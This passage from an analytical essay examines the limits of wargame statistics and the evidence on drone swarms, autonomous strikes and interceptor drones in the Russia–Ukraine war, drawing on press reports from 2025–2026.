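Wong quotes the economist and wargamer Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. One game is enough to uncover such a possibility. RAND's team learned how a puzzling blockade could lead to a missile attack, and planners can now look for ways to prevent that.

Estimating how likely that route is takes many more games. A single game that escalates is compatible with any true rate from about 5 to 100 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because even at a rate of 5 per cent, one game in 20 would escalate. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes a Taiwan blockade wargame that the think tank played 26 times. If 13 of 26 identical games escalated, the true rate would probably be between 30 and 70 per cent, which is still a wide range but excludes rates near 0 or 100 per cent.

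Even that rate would apply only to the game. Designers usually start with a crisis because a game in which nothing happens teaches little. Players also know that nobody will die. If the same group of experts plays every time, 26 games provide less independent evidence than 26 games with different players would.

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* proposes running more games by having people play against AI-generated characters. Shorter, cheaper games would produce more data on decisions than one expensive game. But AI players may decide differently from people, as the two security councils did, and running more games wouldn't remove that difference. It also wouldn't correct a wrong number in the combat table, which would affect all 26 games in the same way.

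## Drone-against-drone combat in Ukraine

Drones now regularly fight other drones over Ukraine, usually one against one. In February 2026 Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the air force's unmanned air defence, said that interceptor drones accounted for about 30 per cent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). These fights provide data on real losses rather than figures chosen by a wargame's designers, but few involve a swarm on either side.

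### Three meanings of "swarm"

Reports on the war most often use "swarm" to mean a large number of drones that arrive together. Russia launched more than 1,900 attack drones and decoys between 22 and 28 November 2026, or about 273 a day, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Such an attack can overwhelm a defence even if no drone has data on the others' positions. RUSI sees evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds are less efficient than smaller ones, because Russia lacks good software for planning the larger ones.

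Some drones also divide up targets among themselves. Russia's V2U attack drones do this by sight, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Each has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in a queue. If the first drone misses the most important target, the next one takes over. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn and take the drones behind it along. This is a small example of how a fault in one drone can spread to others without an opposing swarm.

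Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator tells them which targets to hit. One operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Straits Times that Pasika had helped stop massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones.

A group that also chose its own targets and tactics would be much closer to the swarms in Altmann and Sauer's argument. The think tank CSIS found that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield can find, select and attack targets independently, as reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Others dispute this. A developer claims that drones in an experiment near Bakhmut lost contact with their operator, then searched for targets and attacked on their own,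 according to Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist article, which places the experiment about two years earlier. A military analyst has concluded that Russia has "probably" used a fully autonomous system in combat, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). Even if both are right, a drone can find and attack targets on its own without being part of a swarm.

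### What Swarmer's operators approve

The best-documented software for coordinating drones in combat is Swarmer's, which usually controls three drones. The operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting from 2025. The software times each bomber's attack based on its distance from the target, battery level and remaining bombs.

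The operator can abort a mission, but he can transmit to the drones only once a minute, a limit that makes it harder for an enemy to interfere. If he decides to abort just after a transmission, a drone flying at 15 metres a second will cover about 900 metres before he can send the order.

As of that reporting, the software had no defensive capability and could not make the drones evade fire. Two groups running it could therefore attack each other's operators, but neither would dodge or pursue the other in the air, so they would not meet the first test for a swarm-versus-swarm engagement.

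Nobody outside Swarmer and the army can easily check how often Ukrainian units use the company's swarm technology. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, repeats a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used the technology more than 100 times, so reaching that total would take up to a thousand similar units. blue News reports that the head of the defence ministry's AI centre told AFP in May 2026 that drone swarms were still in the test phase. The larger figure may count every mission that used any Swarmer software, including flights by single drones. Swarmer, a listed company, also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

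### Auterion's 6,000 "autonomous" strikes

Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the drone software company Auterion, told Bloomberg that drones with the company's technology had made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to RTVI. His figure is much larger than the number of autonomous attacks anyone has documented for swarms. Meier also said that drones had used automatic target recognition in hundreds of strikes, and that a person must confirm any target the software picks.

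For most of the 6,000, "autonomous" therefore seems to describe how the drone reached its target, not how the target was chosen. Army Recognition reports that Auterion's on-board computer can guide a drone to a target the operator has selected. In a demonstration for Bloomberg in Maryland, an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned a different part of it to each of five quadcopters. The quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, then flew into the tank one after another.

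Guidance of this kind raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS findings reported by The Decoder, largely because jamming no longer makes the drone miss in the last stretch of its flight. But a drone can use this guidance without communicating with any other drone.

Other reporting also suggests that few of the strikes came from swarms. Small attack drones in Ukraine are still mostly flown one by one, according to Resilience Media. In April 2026 Auterion's joint venture with a Ukrainian manufacturer was still only planning to supply drones that could use its swarm software, as Rozouvan reports in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*. The total comes from the person selling the kits, but it is plausible, since the company had a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 of them, according to Euromaidan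 Press' *FT*.

### Interceptor drones against attack drones

Most attacks on Ukrainian cities have used the Shahed, a propeller-driven drone of Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran-2. Moskalenko, in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, describes how Ukrainians intercept one. After a radar team spots it, a crew launches an interceptor and flies it to the right area. The operator has to find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, approach from behind, and either ram it or detonate the interceptor nearby. Moskalenko mentions no evasive maneuvers by the Shahed.

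Official figures for these interceptions are hard to compare. Ukraine's defence minister said that interceptor systems had shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026). That figure includes various types of drone. Most must have been smaller than Shaheds, because Russia launched only about 7,500 long-range drones even in May, the record month.

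Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026) gives a narrower count for April, but it still combines interceptor drones with helicopters. One branch of the military, the Unmanned Systems Forces, claimed almost 950 targets in a month, including 670 Shahed-type drones.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also attributes about a third of interceptions in February to interceptor drones, but it cites a news story published the day after Cherevashenko's figure, so this is probably the same claim.

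A person can have time to steer the interceptor during a chase. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour takes about a minute and a half to close a three-kilometre gap with a Geran-2 flying at 185. If it chases a jet-powered Geran-4 flying at 500, it falls behind by more than three additional kilometres every minute.

Ukraine is testing head-on attacks against Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*. The two drones would approach each other at a combined speed of 800 kilometres an hour, so an operator who first saw the target a kilometre away would have four and a half seconds to aim. This gives Ukraine a strong reason to automate the final approach, which is the competitive pressure that Altmann and Sauer expected. Manufacturers are already training AI to guide the chase, according to Hürriyet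 Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. If the Russian drones could also dodge automatically, the two aircraft would respond to each other too fast for a person to interrupt, but this would still be a duel between two drones rather than two swarms.

### Has one autonomous swarm fought another?

As of 4 December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a battle between two autonomous swarms, in Ukraine or anywhere else. In September, Ukraine's navy claimed the first battle between unmanned boats, with one boat on each side. It said its boat destroyed the Russian one with a machine gun. The Kyiv Independent, which reported the claim in *'First-ever battle'*, could not verify it independently.

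In a land battle in the autumn that involved larger numbers, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots towards Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them, according to Axe (2026), *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Such a force can still have a human operator for every machine. In a comparable Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control, as The Decoder notes.

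The lack of a public record is fairly weak evidence that no swarm-versus-swarm battle has happened. The head of Ukraine's defence AI centre says there is much about swarms he cannot yet reveal. Video would not settle the question either, because ten drones that split up to attack ten targets look much the same whether software or ten pilots assigned the targets.

Secrecy probably hides some results more than others. A government or company whose swarm had beaten another would have good reason to announce it, as the navy did with its boat. If both swarms had behaved in ways their designers didn't expect, both sides would have reason to keep quiet. Public reporting is therefore least likely to include the events that would best support the claim about unpredictable swarms.

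### How long each side takes to reply

The two sides respond to each other's designs and tactics. Ukraine's defence minister told LB.ua (2026) that after an attack, officials examine the route of every missile and drone, where defenders intercepted it or why they failed, and what crews should change. Russia retests routes where it lost drones, to see whether the defences there have weakened. It has also added Starlink connections and mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another. Auterion's kits help Ukrainian drones keep tracking a target through jamming.

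Ukraine began using interceptor drones against Shaheds much more widely at the end of 2025. By May 2026 its air defences were, at their best, shooting down about 95 per cent of Russia's long-range drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones. Outlook India, citing figures from Ukraine's military, reports that Russia launched about 450 of these in June and 2,850 in August. Russia's reply therefore took roughly six to eight months, much of it presumably spent on production, because Russia already had jet-powered drones. Ukrainian drone crews told Moskalenko that their success against the slower drones was the main reason for the change, though they can't know what Russian planners were thinking.

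Ukraine responded faster, at least formally. On 4 June its commander-in-chief warned that Russia planned to raise the share of jets among its attack drones to half. Ukraine's first jet-powered interceptor officially entered service 11 weeks later, on 21 August.

One new interceptor model is in service, but it does not yet provide a working defence. In a test in early July, several other new interceptors became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres an hour, and some crashed. Mukhina (2026) writes in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* that eight manufacturers had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready, but that combat showed speed alone was not enough. In October, manufacturers expected to need up to six more months to build enough of the new interceptors and train pilots.

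Meanwhile, Ukraine shot down a growing share of jet drones, according to its General Staff's figures. UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* gives the figures for October, Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* gives those for early November, and UNN gives those for late November.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Slower drones stopped |
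|---|---|---|
| October | 66% | 89% |
| 1–10 November | 83% | 91% |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% |

These figures cover all of Ukraine's air defences, including missiles and jamming, so they don't measure how well interceptor drones alone were doing. Fighter aircraft play a key role against the jet drones, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, although some of the new interceptors have also shot down dozens. The figures also come from one of the two armies fighting, which has an interest in reassuring its own people.

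Even with a fairly high interception rate, many drones got through to do damage, including more than 300 in the last week of November. At an interception rate of 95 per cent, about 375 would have got through in all of May, when Russia launched far more.

The two sides are dynamically coupled, but fairly loosely by Perrow's standards. Engineers and commanders had months to develop responses, and when interceptor drones could not catch the jets, fighter aircraft and missiles could partly replace the interceptors. These substitutes were scarce and expensive, but they kept the whole defence from failing when one weapon did.

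Ukraine also expected Russia's jet drones. An engineer on one of its interceptor programmes told The Kyiv Independent that their slow introduction had given his team warning, and that the team already had prototypes fast enough to engage them. Yet in September the deputy commander of an army corps complained publicly that Ukraine had lost the initiative again. So each side may be able to predict the other's next weapon without having a defence ready when it arrives.

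Russia can change some tactics much faster than it can introduce a new aircraft. Rain, fog and low cloud make it harder for an interceptor's operator to see a Shahed, and Ukrainian crews say that Russia times its launches for such weather. On a foggy night Russia can go back to its cheap propeller-driven drones, so Ukraine needs crews ready for those as well as for the jets.
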